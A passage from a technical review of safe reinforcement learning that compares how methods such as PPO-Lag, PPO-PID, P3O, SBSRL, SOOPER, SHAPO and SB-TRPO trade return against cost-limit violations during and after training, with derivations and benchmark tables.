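On Point Goal and Point Push, a safe policy can achieve as much return as an unsafe one. FOCOPS matches PPO's return on Point Push with about a ninth of the cost. The other three methods achieve between 27% and 74% of PPO's return on that task, mostly because they failed to learn better policies that the cost limit allows.

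### Learning speed and cumulative violation

Tomilin and colleagues measured learning speed as reward efficiency, the normalised area under the curve of return over training. If $\hat{J}_r(n)$ is the return after $n$ of $N$ training steps and $R$ is the reference return used for normalising, this is

$$\text{reward efficiency} = \frac{1}{N\,R}\int_{0}^{N} \hat{J}_r(n)\, dn .$$

A run scores 0.9 if its return rises linearly to $R$ over the first fifth of training and then stays there, and 0.5 if the same rise takes all of training. A low score can also mean that the return levelled off early, well below $R$.

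P3O has the highest reward efficiency, at 0.59, followed by PPO-Lag at 0.51 and PPO-PID at 0.48. P3O also has the highest cumulative violation on every task but one. PPO-Lag and PPO-PID learn at nearly the same speed, but PPO-PID has the lower cumulative violation on every task where either exceeds the limit.

P3O leads mostly because it learns sooner. Averaged over the eight level 1 tasks, its final return is 72% of PPO's, compared with 69% for PPO-Lag, and the difference comes mainly from Point Push. On Humanoid Velocity, P3O's final return is two thirds of PPO-Lag's.

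The long runs make cumulative violation look small. A cumulative violation of $v$ means an average excess of $v\,d$ per episode. Over the $N/T$ episodes of training, this adds up to

$$\text{total excess cost} = v\, d\, \frac{N}{T} .$$

With 1,000-step episodes, a cumulative violation of 0.01 in CRAX amounts to 0.01 × 25 × 500,000 = 125,000 units of excess cost. A run of 10 million steps would need a cumulative violation of 0.5 to reach the same total. The scores can rank methods within one CRAX task, but a score close to zero does not mean training did little harm.

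Early harm is also hard to see in detail because Tomilin and colleagues logged return and cost once every million steps, or 500 times per run. If a method learned as fast as PPO-Lag did in the Ant check, all of its learning would fall within the first one or two measurements.

### Why P3O exceeds the limit

P3O penalises cost only above the limit, and a penalty factor $\kappa$ controls how strongly. The theorem in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* requires $\kappa$ to be at least as large as the ideal Lagrangian weight. With a smaller $\kappa$, the best policy for the penalised problem may break the limit. Nobody knows the ideal weight in advance, and a very large $\kappa$ is also risky because the error from using data collected by the previous policy grows in proportion to $\kappa$.

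In CRAX, $\kappa$ starts at 0.01 and changes by a factor of 1.1 when it rises and 0.9 when it falls. It therefore takes 49 consecutive increases to reach 1. PPO-Lag's weight starts at zero but grows by three times the excess cost per step. On Point Goal, an agent with PPO's cost of about 100 per episode would raise it by

$$3 \times \frac{100 - 25}{1000} = 0.225$$

at each update, so it would pass 1 after five updates. On Humanoid Velocity, with PPO's cost of 1,153 in 2,000 steps, one update would be enough. The two weights do not multiply exactly the same quantity, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that P3O trains for much longer with almost no penalty. That would explain both its fast learning and its violations.

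OmniSafe's developers found the opposite order. Their *Case Study* compares the episodic costs of PPO-Lag and P3O over all of training, on four tasks with five seeds and 10 million steps. P3O's costs oscillate less and exceed the limit less often, while PPO-Lag earns slightly more reward. P3O also overshot less than the comparison methods in its inventors' experiments.

Different settings could explain the reversal. The P3O paper either raised $\kappa$ repeatedly within each policy update or rescaled the data so that one fixed $\kappa$ worked across tasks. Neither version spends dozens of updates with a tiny penalty. In SafePO, PPO-Lag is the slow method because its weight needs about 29 updates to reach 1. If OmniSafe's runs used a similar setting, the method that was slower to start penalising cost did more harm on each benchmark. CRAX's result would then be good evidence about slow penalties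 but not about P3O in general, for which it would be weak evidence.

### Why PID control reduces violations

PPO-PID's advantage is easier to explain. Stooke and colleagues treated training with an adjustable weight as a physical system and showed that the ordinary Lagrangian rule makes it oscillate like a spring.

A simplified case shows how. Let $x$ be the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit, and suppose that reward alone pushes $x$ up at a constant speed of 1, while the weight $\lambda$ pushes it down:

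$$\dot{x} = 1 - \lambda .$$

A dot means the rate of change over training. Under the ordinary rule, $\lambda$ grows in proportion to the excess, $\dot{\lambda} = \alpha x$. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

$$\ddot{x} = -\alpha x ,$$

which is the equation of a spring without friction. The cost swings above and below the limit forever. A higher $\alpha$ makes the swings faster but does not stop them.

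The PID rule's term for the present excess adds $\beta x$ to the weight. The same substitution now gives

$$\ddot{x} = -\alpha x - \beta \dot{x} .$$

The new term acts like friction and makes the swings die out. Stooke and colleagues derived the general version for many policy parameters, where the added term can only increase the damping. They left a more rigorous analysis for later work, and a neural network trained on noisy data behaves much less regularly than a spring.

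Damping reduces cumulative violation even when it leaves the average cost unchanged, because only the part of each swing above the limit counts.

Other comparisons mostly agree with CRAX. OmniSafe reports that the PID rule markedly reduces the most extreme costs of PPO-Lag. But its analysis excludes points more than three standard deviations from the average, which removes some of those extremes.

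The exception comes from *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), which proposes another rule for the weight and compares it with both existing ones. With PPO, the average cost during training was lower under the PID rule than under the ordinary rule on CarButton (69.0 against 84.1) and RacecarGoal (49.0 against 54.2), but higher on RacecarPush (49.7 against 35.5). The spreads range from about 16 to 48, so none of the three differences is conclusive. CRAX's finding is more consistent across tasks, but it also comes from one set of control settings.

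It is uncertain how much return PPO-PID gives up for its safer training. Its final return at level 1 averages 62% of PPO's, compared with 69% for PPO-Lag. Almost all of that gap comes from Walker Pathway, where the cost limit should make no difference to the best policy. Without that task, the averages are 63% for PPO-PID and 64% for PPO-Lag.

### When the limit does not bind

PPO ignores cost, yet it ends with a cost of 15.0 on Walker Pathway and 20.2 on Humanoid Height at level 1, both below the limit of 25. A limit that the unconstrained agent already meets does not bind, so the ideal weight on cost is zero, and a perfect safe method would find the same policy as a perfect unconstrained one.

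Such tasks therefore cannot measure how much return is lost to safety. The safe methods' returns still differ greatly from PPO's. On Humanoid Height, the four methods in the level 1 table earn between 45% and 71% of PPO's return, with costs below 8. On Walker Pathway, P3O and PPO-Lag earn about 10% more than PPO, while PPO-PID earns 44% less. These gaps must come from chance, settings, or penalties early in training that steered the agent toward a worse way of walking. The same causes probably explain some of the apparent loss from safety on tasks where the limit does bind.

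Returns can differ widely by chance alone. The levels of Humanoid Velocity differ only in the speed limit, which PPO ignores, so PPO's return should be about the same at each level. But it is 5,376 at level 1, 5,966 at level 2 and 2,583 at level 3.

This also explains PPO's two wins, which are on Humanoid Height at level 1 and on Walker Pathway at level 2, where its cost is 21.8. PPO would have failed both under a somewhat lower cost limit, so neither win is evidence that an agent can be safe without being trained for safety.

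### Humanoid Velocity: safe at the end, unsafe on the way

The cost limit in Humanoid Velocity clearly binds, since PPO's final cost is 46 times the limit. All four methods with training-time results end within the limit, with costs between 3 and 20. All four would therefore count as safe in a benchmark that scored only finished policies. During training, however, PPO-Lag, PPO-PID and P3O exceeded the limit, and only FOCOPS stayed within it.

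FOCOPS barely learned to run, with a return only 4% of PPO's, so it was probably too slow to break the speed limit. Its lack of violations therefore does not show that it controls cost well during training. It is also not good evidence for the theoretical bound of Zhang and colleagues, which does not cover the trained network.

Something other than the constraint probably prevented FOCOPS from learning. FOCOPS also earns only 11% of PPO's return on Walker Pathway, where the limit does not bind, and almost nothing on Spider Lift. In OmniSafe's comparison it earned 71% of PPO's return on the Humanoid velocity task, so it can learn to run with other settings. One possible cause is a safeguard that Zhang and colleagues built into the algorithm, which discards data from states where the new policy has moved too far from the old one. If that happens often, the policy hardly changes.

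An agent that never moves would get zero cumulative violation on this task, which is the best possible result. A training-time score therefore needs a measure of return beside it. Reward efficiency helps to distinguish an agent that does nothing from one that earns reward without violations.

### Tighter and looser limits

Tomilin and colleagues also trained agents with cost limits of 15 and 35. Tightening the limit from 25 to 15 lowered return more than loosening it to 35 raised return.

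For perfect methods, the loss from tightening could never be smaller than the gain from loosening. Let $V(d)$ be the highest return that any policy can achieve with a limit of $d$. Suppose that an agent tosses a coin before each episode and follows either the best policy for a limit of 15 or the best policy for a limit of 35. Its average cost is at most 25 and its average return is halfway between the two. The best policy for a limit of 25 must do at least as well, so

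$$V(25) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\big(V(15) + V(35)\big), \quad \text{or} \quad V(25) - V(15) \ge V(35) - V(25) .$$

For example, if the best return is 20 with a limit of 15 and 30 with a limit of 35, a return of at least 25 is possible with a limit of 25. Tightening the limit from 25 to 15 then lowers the best return by at least 5, while loosening it from 25 to 35 raises the best return by at most 5.

Trained agents are imperfect, so this result was not guaranteed. It suggests that the methods were responding to the limit in roughly the right way, despite the noise in individual scores.

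The slope of $V$ at a given limit is the ideal Lagrangian weight, the return gained per extra unit of permitted cost. It is zero where the limit does not bind and rises as the limit gets tighter. A common way to make training safer is to train with a limit below the real one, so that overshoots do less harm. Because of the rising slope, each further unit of margin lowers the return by at least as much as the one before.

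## Methods designed to stay safe throughout training, 2025 and 2026

CPO broke the cost limit in Safety Gym despite its theorem about cost during training, and researchers have since tried other ways to make training safer. Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning (SBSRL) and SOOPER have theorems that bound the cost of every policy used in training, provided a safe policy is available at the start. SHAPO has no such theorem, but modifies existing methods to reduce their cost during training. SB-TRPO aims for zero cost in the finished policy and does not address safety during training, so its results only concern the end of training.

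Of the four, only SBSRL and SOOPER appear in the same comparison. Most of the evidence therefore comes from comparing each method with its own baselines.

### SBSRL tests each policy in many possible environments

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, have the agent learn a model that predicts how the environment responds to each action. They use a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives both a prediction and its uncertainty. Early in training, many different environments are consistent with the data. SBSRL draws $M$ of them at random and accepts a policy $\pi$ only if its expected cost is low enough in every one:

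$$J_c(\pi, f^m) \le d - \Delta \quad \text{for } m = 1, \dots, M .$$

Here $f^m$ is one of the sampled environments and $\Delta$ is a safety margin. As data accumulate, SBSRL trims the sampled environments to fit them, and more policies pass the safety test. Among the policies that pass and visit enough uncertain situations to be informative, it picks the one with the highest predicted return. Exploration ends when no safe policy is informative enough.

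Under the safety theorem, every policy used in training has an expected cost of at most $d$, with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$. With $\delta = 0.025$, that probability is at least 95%. With enough samples, at least one sample is probably close to the real environment. A policy that is safe in that sample is also safe in the real environment, because the margin covers the remaining difference.

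The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The environment's random noise is Gaussian.
- The real environment differs from an initial model by no more than a known amount.
- At least one policy is safe, with some room to spare, in every environment that the initial model allows.

The number of samples needed can be very large. If the environment has $n$ state variables and $B$ is the bound on the initial model's error, then

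$$M \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln\!\big(1 - e^{-n(B^2/2 + \varphi(\zeta))}\big)} ,$$

where $\zeta$ is how closely one sample has to match the real environment, and $\varphi$ grows as $\zeta$ shrinks. With $n = 4$, $B = 2$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives about 8,900 samples even if $\varphi$ is zero.

Long episodes make the required match much closer. The margin is

$$\Delta = \zeta\,\sqrt{n}\;\frac{T^2\, C_{\max}}{\sigma} ,$$

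where $C_{\max}$ is the highest cost per step and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps, as in Safety Gym, with $n = 4$, $C_{\max} = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.01$. To keep the margin down to 5 units of cost, one sample would have to match the real environment to within 0.000000025 everywhere.

Vignola and colleagues used 30 samples in their Gaussian-process experiments. Their main experiments also redrew the environment at every step, which the theory does not cover, and penalised unsafe plans instead of strictly excluding them. The results are therefore evidence that the design works, but not a test of the theorem.

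### SBSRL's results

The Gaussian-process version of SBSRL learned two small tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a moving cart. Over five seeds, it stayed within the limit throughout training and reached near-optimal returns. A variant that checked each policy only in the average predicted environment broke the limit on both tasks. On the pendulum, SBSRL also learned faster than ActSafe, an earlier method that has a similar guarantee but ignores reward during its first few episodes.

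Gaussian processes become slow on large datasets, since doubling the data multiplies the computation by about eight. For harder tasks, Vignola and colleagues replaced them with five neural networks, and stated that the theorems do not carry over to this version. They compared it with SOOPER and MBPO, a model-based method without extra caution, on five simulated tasks, including a Safety Gym goal task, a humanoid and a race car, with 25 runs per task. The neural-network version stayed within the limit in every episode and earned more than the safe baselines, while MBPO broke the limit on some tasks.

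They also trained a real remote-controlled race car to drive around a stack of tyres. The car started with a model built from 25,000 steps of safe driving and then learned for 75 episodes, with three seeds. Its return rose above the starting policy's, and its cost stayed within the limit. A version that used only the average of the five networks' cost estimates had higher costs during training.

### Why single episodes can exceed a guaranteed limit

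The race car's cost was the kinetic energy it lost in collisions, and the limit was set at 15 to allow light contact with the tyres. SBSRL's theorem limits expected cost, an average over starting positions and random noise, so a car that meets the limit on average may still crash much harder in an individual episode. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026) point out in *Safe Score Matching* that even the best policy under such a limit can be unsafe in some episodes.

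Since cost cannot be negative, an average limit does restrict how often bad episodes happen. If $C$ is the cost of one episode, then

$$P(C \ge k\,d) \le \frac{1}{k} .$$

With a limit of 25, at most half of all episodes can cost 50 or more.

In the cart experiments, averaging over test episodes hid a larger violation. One variant of SBSRL exceeded the limit of 1.5, apparently in only one of five runs, judging by the published mean and standard deviation. The average over five test episodes in that run was at most about 0.03 above the limit, while the worst episode was about 0.13 above it.

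*Safe Score Matching* replaces the limit on average cost with a condition that must hold at every step. But the agent must learn from data which actions keep it safe, so Li and colleagues test the trained policy's safety experimentally. Vignola and colleagues leave step-by-step guarantees for later work.

### SOOPER hands control to a cautious policy

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start with a policy that is safe but earns little, trained in a simulator or on recorded data. A second policy then learns to do better. SOOPER lets it take an action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ only if

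$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\, Q_c(s_t, a_t) < d .$$

The first term is the discounted cost of the episode so far. The second is a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the cautious policy took over after this action. Suppose the limit is 25, the agent has incurred a cost of 15, and discounting is negligible. The new policy acts if the estimate is 8, but the cautious policy acts if it is 11, because the total would exceed the limit.

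This rule keeps the expected discounted cost of every training episode within the limit, with probability at least $1 - \delta$. Its assumptions are similar to SBSRL's: Gaussian noise, known bounds on how irregular the environment can be, and a starting policy that is safe in every environment the initial model allows. A single episode can still exceed the limit, because $Q_c$ estimates an average cost and the actual cost after the cautious policy takes over may be higher.

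A second theorem shows that, over $N$ episodes, the total shortfall in return against the best safe policy grows no faster than $\sqrt{N}$ times a factor that depends on how hard the environment is to model. If that factor stayed constant, quadrupling the number of episodes would halve the bound on the average shortfall per episode.

The new policy is trained in a learned model, where an episode ends when the cautious policy would take over. The agent then receives a low estimate of what the cautious policy would earn from there, so it learns to keep control whenever it can safely do better. This resembles early termination, except that only simulated episodes end early. A real robot continues under the cautious policy, so its return covers a full episode.

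Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including a Safety Gym goal task, two walking robots and a race car. The starting policies had learned under slightly different physics, as if in an imperfect simulator. The baselines were CRPO, a Lagrangian method and SAILR, an earlier method that also falls back on a backup policy. All three had the same starting policy and used a learned model.

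The study reports the highest average cost at any point in training. If that value is within the limit, cumulative violation is zero. SOOPER stayed within the limit on all five tasks, and its final return matched or exceeded that of every baseline that also stayed within it. This comparison leaves out baselines that exceeded the limit, so it does not show whether an agent could have achieved a higher return by being less safe.

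SOOPER also trained a policy on a real race car, with five seeds. The return rose to roughly double that of the starting policy, and the cost stayed within the limit throughout training.

### How cautious SOOPER needs to be

Wendl and colleagues trained three starting policies for SOOPER on PointGoal2, each prepared for a different gap between the simulator and the real task. A more cautious starting policy lowered the return at first, but SOOPER stayed within the limit with all three and converged to the same near-optimal return.

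Caution during learning had a small price. For each step, SOOPER adds the model's uncertainty, multiplied by a weight, to the predicted cost. The theorem sets this weight at

$$\lambda = \bar{C}\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{(1+\sqrt{n})\,\beta}{\sigma} ,$$

where $\bar{C}$ is the larger of two bounds, one on cost per step and one on the model's initial uncertainty, and $\beta$ sets the width of the model's confidence interval. With $\bar{C} = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$, $n = 4$, $\beta = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the weight is about 5,900. An uncertainty of only 0.001 would then add almost 6 to the predicted cost of each step, and the cautious policy would rarely give up control.

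Wendl and colleagues varied the weight in an experiment on the cart-pole task. Higher weights kept the cost within the limit more consistently but gave somewhat lower returns, a loss the researchers describe as insignificant.

The starting policy also helped the agent learn the task. In one experiment on PointGoal1, the targets were half the usual size. A hand-made backup that braked the robot kept it within the limit, but the agent learned more slowly than with SOOPER's cautious policy. When the new policy had to learn from scratch, it failed to converge within 200 episodes with either backup.

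### SHAPO gives more weight to rare mistakes

*SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) changes how an existing method updates its policy. Before each update, it shifts the policy slightly in the direction that makes it worse. It then computes an update that would improve this worse policy and applies it to the original. The aim is to avoid updates that look good only because the agent has little data.

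A simplified case shows the effect. Suppose that the policy chooses actions from a normal distribution, and consider one action $r$ standard deviations from the average. Let $A$ be its advantage, which is positive if the action turned out better than the policy's average and negative if it turned out worse. The ordinary update has size $|A|\,r$, while SHAPO's has size

$$|A|\,r'\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r^2 - r'^2}{2}\Big), \qquad r' = \begin{cases} r - \rho & \text{if } A < 0, \\ r + \rho & \text{if } A > 0, \end{cases}$$

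where $\rho$ is the size of the shift. With $\rho = 0.1$, SHAPO reacts about 30% more strongly than usual to a bad action three standard deviations from the average, and about 24% less strongly to an equally rare good one. At one standard deviation, the difference is only about 1%.

The effect is probably smaller in practice. The setting that most often worked best in the experiments corresponds to $\rho \approx 0.014$, which changes the response to those rare actions by only about 4%. The simplified case has no neural network and only one state, so it explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

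Mani and colleagues also interpret the shift as a level of pessimism about the policy's true performance. If every training step counted as an independent observation, the shift under their most common setting for SHAPO would correspond to performance at the bottom 5% of the plausible range after about 13,500 steps. By 10 million steps, it would correspond to performance 45 standard deviations below the average, which is absurdly pessimistic. They acknowledge that steps are not independent and that the effective number of observations is unknown, so the interpretation does not give a usable bound on cost.

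### SHAPO's effect on cost rate and return

Mani and colleagues trained CPO, CRPO, TRPO-PID and TRPO-Sauté with and without SHAPO for 10 million steps on PointGoal1 and PointButton1, using five seeds and a cost limit of 10. They plotted final return against cost rate, and SHAPO improved final return, cost rate or both in every comparison. On PointGoal1, TRPO-Sauté already had the lowest cost rate, and SHAPO lowered it further without reducing return.

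These are relative improvements. A cost limit of 10 per 1,000-step episode corresponds to a cost rate of 0.01, and SHAPO does not guarantee that any method will meet this limit.

The other two tasks were to make Ant and Walker2d, a two-legged robot, run without falling. SHAPO reduced the total number of falls, but these tasks are a poor test of how much return an agent gives up for safety. A fall ends the episode, so an agent that falls less can easily earn more reward. When Mani and colleagues added SHAPO to ordinary PPO, it helped on both tasks but had little effect on HalfCheetah, where a fall does not end the episode.

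SHAPO also had an advantage in tuning. The base methods used settings from libraries such as OmniSafe, whose published comparison uses a cost limit of 25, not 10. Mani and colleagues kept those settings fixed while searching for the best values of SHAPO's two settings, so some of the improvement may come from the search.

The starting weight on cost in TRPO-PID controls the balance between return and cost. SHAPO improved that balance at every starting weight tested, which makes tuning less likely to explain the whole effect. In separate tests of the method's two parts, the change to the policy update lowered the cost rate. A similar change to the critic, the network that predicts future reward and cost, improved return but not safety.

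### SB-TRPO aims for zero cost

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue in *SB-TRPO* that a cost limit of 25 makes sense for wear or battery use, but not for collisions with people. They assume that training takes place in a simulator and want the finished policy to incur no cost.

With a limit of zero, any cost at all makes CPO take a recovery step, which ignores reward. SB-TRPO instead works out two updates, one that raises return as much as possible and one that lowers cost as much as possible, and mixes them. The mixture has to achieve a fixed share $\beta$ of the largest possible reduction in cost, usually 75%. Suppose that the cost update would lower cost by 4 and the reward update would raise it by 2. The mixture has to lower cost by 3, so it consists of five sixths of the cost update and one sixth of the reward update:

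$$\tfrac{5}{6} \times (-4) + \tfrac{1}{6} \times 2 = -3 .$$

In a task with a finite number of states, if zero cost is possible, the exact version of this update converges to it and to the highest return that a zero-cost policy can achieve. It also never raises expected cost from one policy to the next, so no later policy is more harmful than the starting one. The practical version relies on estimates, so cost can rise during training. On Car Circle, for example, policies that had reached almost zero cost sometimes became unsafe again.

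Wagner and colleagues trained SB-TRPO and ten baselines for 20 million steps, with five seeds, on five level 2 navigation tasks and two velocity tasks. The table shows two of the navigation tasks. C-TRPO is a variant of CPO that Milosevic and colleagues designed to keep updates away from unsafe policies.

| Method | Car Circle return | Cost | Zero-cost episodes | Point Goal return | Cost | Zero-cost episodes |
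|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 7.5 | 0.28 | 99% | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |
| PPO-Lag | 8.7 | 22 | 86% | 2.8 | 42 | 47% |
| TRPO-Lag | 13 | 18 | 81% | 0.11 | 17 | 79% |
| CPPO-PID | 1.3 | 27 | 91% | −2.3 | 17 | 81% |
| RCPO | 11 | 13 | 90% | 0.00 | 12 | 85% |
| CPO | 0.96 | 0.98 | 99% | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |
| PCPO | 12 | 4.4 | 89% | −1.6 | 18 | 81% |
| C-TRPO | 0.56 | 3.9 | 97% | −2.5 | 8.7 | 88% |
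| CUP | 9.6 | 48 | 75% | 7.2 | 110 | 15% |
| FOCOPS | 8.4 | 3.9 | 96% | 6.5 | 88 | 34% |
| P3O | 7.6 | 11 | 94% | 0.05 | 36 | 64% |

SB-TRPO does well on Car Circle, where it is as safe as CPO and its return is almost eight times as high. On Point Goal, no method with a clearly positive return has zero cost in as many as 70% of episodes. SB-TRPO's average cost there is 18, which would pass the usual test of an average below 25. But the 32% of its episodes that have any cost average about 56, more than twice that limit.

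The returns are also low compared with those of an agent that ignores cost. On Car Goal at level 2, SB-TRPO has a return of 2.1 and a cost of 18. Its return is about 7% of the 31.6 that unconstrained PPO reached in SafePO's runs.

The velocity tasks are easier. On Hopper, SB-TRPO and CPO get similar returns (860 and 880), with zero cost in nearly every episode. On Swimmer, SB-TRPO gets a return of 49, with zero cost in 98% of episodes, while P3O gets 110, with zero cost in 88%.

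### The zero limit puts the baselines at a disadvantage

Wagner and colleagues ran the baselines with a cost limit of zero but otherwise kept SafePO's default settings, which Ji and colleagues had used with a limit of 25. With a zero limit, the weight a Lagrangian method puts on cost can never fall, because cost can't be below zero. Early accidents can therefore leave the agent too cautious for the rest of training.

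Four baselines also ran with a limit of 15. The next table shows the results on Point Goal. "Safe return" is the average return when any episode with a cost counts as zero. SB-TRPO's safe return on this task is 1.6, and 68% of its episodes have zero cost.

| Method | Safe return, limit 0 | Zero-cost episodes | Safe return, limit 15 | Zero-cost episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lag | 0.09 | 79% | −0.18 | 82% |
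| CPO | −1.3 | 86% | 0.29 | 69% |
| RCPO | −0.01 | 85% | 1.0 | 71% |
| C-TRPO | −2.2 | 88% | 1.2 | 66% |

With the looser limit, RCPO and C-TRPO come close to SB-TRPO on both measures, and the remaining differences are within the variation between seeds. Much of SB-TRPO's lead on this task therefore comes from the limit chosen for the baselines.

SB-TRPO's advantage is clearer on the other tasks. On Car Circle, C-TRPO with a cost limit of 15 has a higher safe return than SB-TRPO (11 against 7.5), but only 69% of C-TRPO's episodes have zero cost. On Swimmer, the four baselines have almost no zero-cost episodes at the same limit. This is expected, since an agent allowed to exceed the speed limit for 15 steps per episode has a reason to do so in every episode.

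### Stronger guarantees do not necessarily mean lower returns

C-TRPO's low return comes from the zero cost limit and not from its safety guarantee alone. Its safe return on Point Goal rises from −2.2 to 1.2 when only the limit changes and its theoretical basis stays the same. On their own, the zero-limit results might suggest that stronger guarantees lower returns, since CPO and C-TRPO both apply a constraint within each update and both have very low returns.

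Wendl and colleagues combined SOOPER's rule for switching to the cautious policy with CRPO as the learning method. The safety theorem still applies to this combination, which learned more slowly and got a lower return than SOOPER. Since the guarantee is the same, the difference must come from how the agent learns.

SBSRL also loses little return. Its neural-network version had about the same return as a variant that used only the average cost estimate, and it stayed within the limit more reliably. Vignola and colleagues also compared three ways of sampling environments with the Gaussian-process version. On the pendulum, the method closest to the theorem had a final return of −190.3, slightly worse than the −185.5 of the method used in their main experiments. The two were practically equal on the cart.

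Extra caution reduced return in several experiments. SBSRL with more neural networks stayed further below the limit on the cart but had a slightly lower return. Raising $\beta$ in SB-TRPO produced more zero-cost episodes and lower return, with an almost linear trade-off between the two. The loss can be large. In a version of SB-TRPO with a critic, raising $\beta$ from 0.75 to 0.8 on Car Goal reduced safe return from 5.9 to 2.3 and increased the share of zero-cost episodes from 40% to 62%. These trade-offs are between the return and safety of the finished policy, so they do not show how much return an agent loses by training more safely.

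Guaranteeing safety throughout training can permanently lower return if the agent can reach the best safe policy only by passing through unsafe ones. Suppose a walking robot is safe when it shuffles and when it runs, but falls often at every speed in between. An agent that starts by shuffling, changes its policy gradually, and must always stay safe will keep shuffling. SBSRL's optimality theorem therefore compares the final policy only with policies connected to a safe starting policy by a continuous path of policies that are all safe by a small margin.

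SOOPER's theorem compares the method with the best safe policy without this restriction, possibly because the method can try part of a new behaviour and let the cautious policy finish the episode. None of the experiments uses a task designed to have such a gap, so they do not show how often it matters.

### What safer training costs besides return

SBSRL and SOOPER appear to lose little return partly because they start with useful knowledge. Most methods in the earlier benchmarks started from a random policy, so their returns and training costs are not directly comparable with those of SBSRL and SOOPER. In the SOOPER study, every method started from the same policy, which makes the comparison fairer but also makes the baselines safer during training than they would otherwise be.

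Obtaining that knowledge can itself cause harm. For one PointGoal1 experiment, Wendl and colleagues trained the cautious policy on 2 million recorded steps, or 2,000 full-length Safety Gym episodes. If the policy that produced those data averaged a cost of 50 per episode, it would have incurred a total cost of 100,000 before SOOPER's training began. Vignola and colleagues likewise allow the policy that collects data for their simulated tasks to be unsafe. The plots of training cost start after this stage. Using a simulator avoids the problem only if the simulator is accurate enough to produce a policy that is safe in the real environment.

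Both methods also need a model that accurately estimates how uncertain its predictions are. If the model underestimates that uncertainty, SBSRL may accept an unsafe policy and SOOPER may hand over control too late. SOOPER stayed safe when Wendl and colleagues added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to actions that range from −1 to 1, even though the starting policies had been trained without them. However, a disturbance of known size is a milder test than an environment where the model's predictions are fundamentally wrong.

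SHAPO and SB-TRPO need neither a safe starting policy nor a model of the environment. SHAPO increased training time on PointGoal1 from 85 to 100 minutes. SB-TRPO needs less computation than its baselines because its main version has no critic to train. Each round of updates took 0.26 seconds on Point Goal, compared with 5.85 for TRPO-Lag and about 70 for PPO-Lag.

The tasks differ in difficulty too. SBSRL's provable version has learned only to swing up a pendulum and a pole. No results have been published for SBSRL or SOOPER on the button tasks, where most of OmniSafe's safe methods earned almost no reward. A cautious starting policy would be harder to get on those tasks because some of the hazards move.

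## How much return is lost by safer training

An agent that has to meet a cost limit gets a lower return than one trained with PPO, regardless of how it learned, because the policies with the highest returns are usually unsafe. It may lose more return if it also has to keep its cost down while learning. Most benchmark tables do not separate these two reductions in return.

### Separating the two losses

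Suppose that methods A and B end training with about the same episodic cost, but A exceeded the limit much less along the way. The gap between PPO and method A then splits into two parts:

$$J_r^{\text{PPO}} - J_r^{\text{A}} = \underbrace{\big(J_r^{\text{PPO}} - J_r^{\text{B}}\big)}_{\text{loss from the limit}} + \underbrace{\big(J_r^{\text{B}} - J_r^{\text{A}}\big)}_{\text{loss from safer training}}$$

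On OmniSafe's Ant velocity task, for example, the return is 5,978 with PPO, 3,262 with PPO-Lag and 3,213 with CPPO-PID. If the PID rule reduced violations there, as it did in CRAX, then the limit lowered the return by 2,716 and safer training lowered it by a further 49.

The split only works if the two methods have similar final costs. A method that ends far below the cost limit loses return that the limit would have allowed, and one that ends above it gains return by exceeding the limit. The two methods should also share the same base algorithm, since TRPO and PPO reach different returns even without a constraint.

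Even a well-matched pair does not show that the loss was unavoidable, because method A may simply learn badly. If a third method trains as safely as A and matches B's return, training that safely did not require the lower return.

### What the Safety Gym averages can show

Of the safe methods that Ray and colleagues tested, only PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag end close to the cost limit, so only these two are usable. Each table cell gives normalised return and normalised cost rate.

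| Tasks | PPO-Lag | TRPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|
| All 18 | 0.240 / 0.245 | 0.331 / 0.265 |
| Point | 0.348 / 0.278 | 0.565 / 0.274 |
| Car | 0.373 / 0.238 | 0.374 / 0.244 |
| Doggo | 0.000 / 0.218 | 0.054 / 0.277 |

Over all 18 tasks, PPO-Lag has an 8% lower cost rate and a 27% lower return than TRPO-Lag, but most of the lost return does not come with safer training. The Point robot's tasks account for 80% of the gap in return, and on them TRPO-Lag has both a higher return and a lower cost rate. The Doggo tasks account for 97% of the gap in cost rate. On the Car tasks, the two methods are practically equal.

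Only the Doggo results look like a trade of return for safety. PPO-Lag's cost rate is 21% lower than TRPO-Lag's and its return is zero, but TRPO-Lag's return is only 5% of PPO's. The TRPO-Lag robot has barely learned to walk, so this comparison is weak evidence of how much return a competent robot would have to give up for safety.

The underlying algorithms also differ. On the Car tasks, TRPO-Lag keeps 32% of the return of unconstrained TRPO, and PPO-Lag keeps 37% of the return of unconstrained PPO, so which method ranks higher on these tasks depends on the baseline used for comparison.

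Three seeds per task are enough to detect some of these differences but not others. Each Point average covers 18 runs per method, three on each of six tasks. If results on a task vary between seeds with a standard deviation of $s$, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of

$$s\,\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{18}} = \tfrac{s}{3} .$$

The Safety Gym tables do not include $s$. If $s$ is 0.3 for normalised return, the standard error is 0.1, and TRPO-Lag's lead of 0.217 on the Point tasks is probably real. If $s$ is 0.05 for the cost rate, the standard error is about 0.017, four times the observed difference of 0.004. Confirming a difference that small would take roughly 200 seeds per task, and more seeds would not remove any bias from the hand-tuned settings.

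In Safety Gym, the two methods trained about equally safely wherever they learned anything, so the benchmark's averages give no usable estimate of how much return is lost by training more safely.

### Changing only the rule for the cost weight

Stooke and colleagues ran a much better-controlled comparison in 2020. They kept PPO, the neural network and the tasks the same, and changed only how the weight on cost responds to the measured cost.

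Under the ordinary Lagrangian rule, the cost oscillates. In the learning curves, the weight lags the cost by a quarter of a cycle, which is typical of a poorly tuned integral controller.

The PID rule computes the weight from three quantities:

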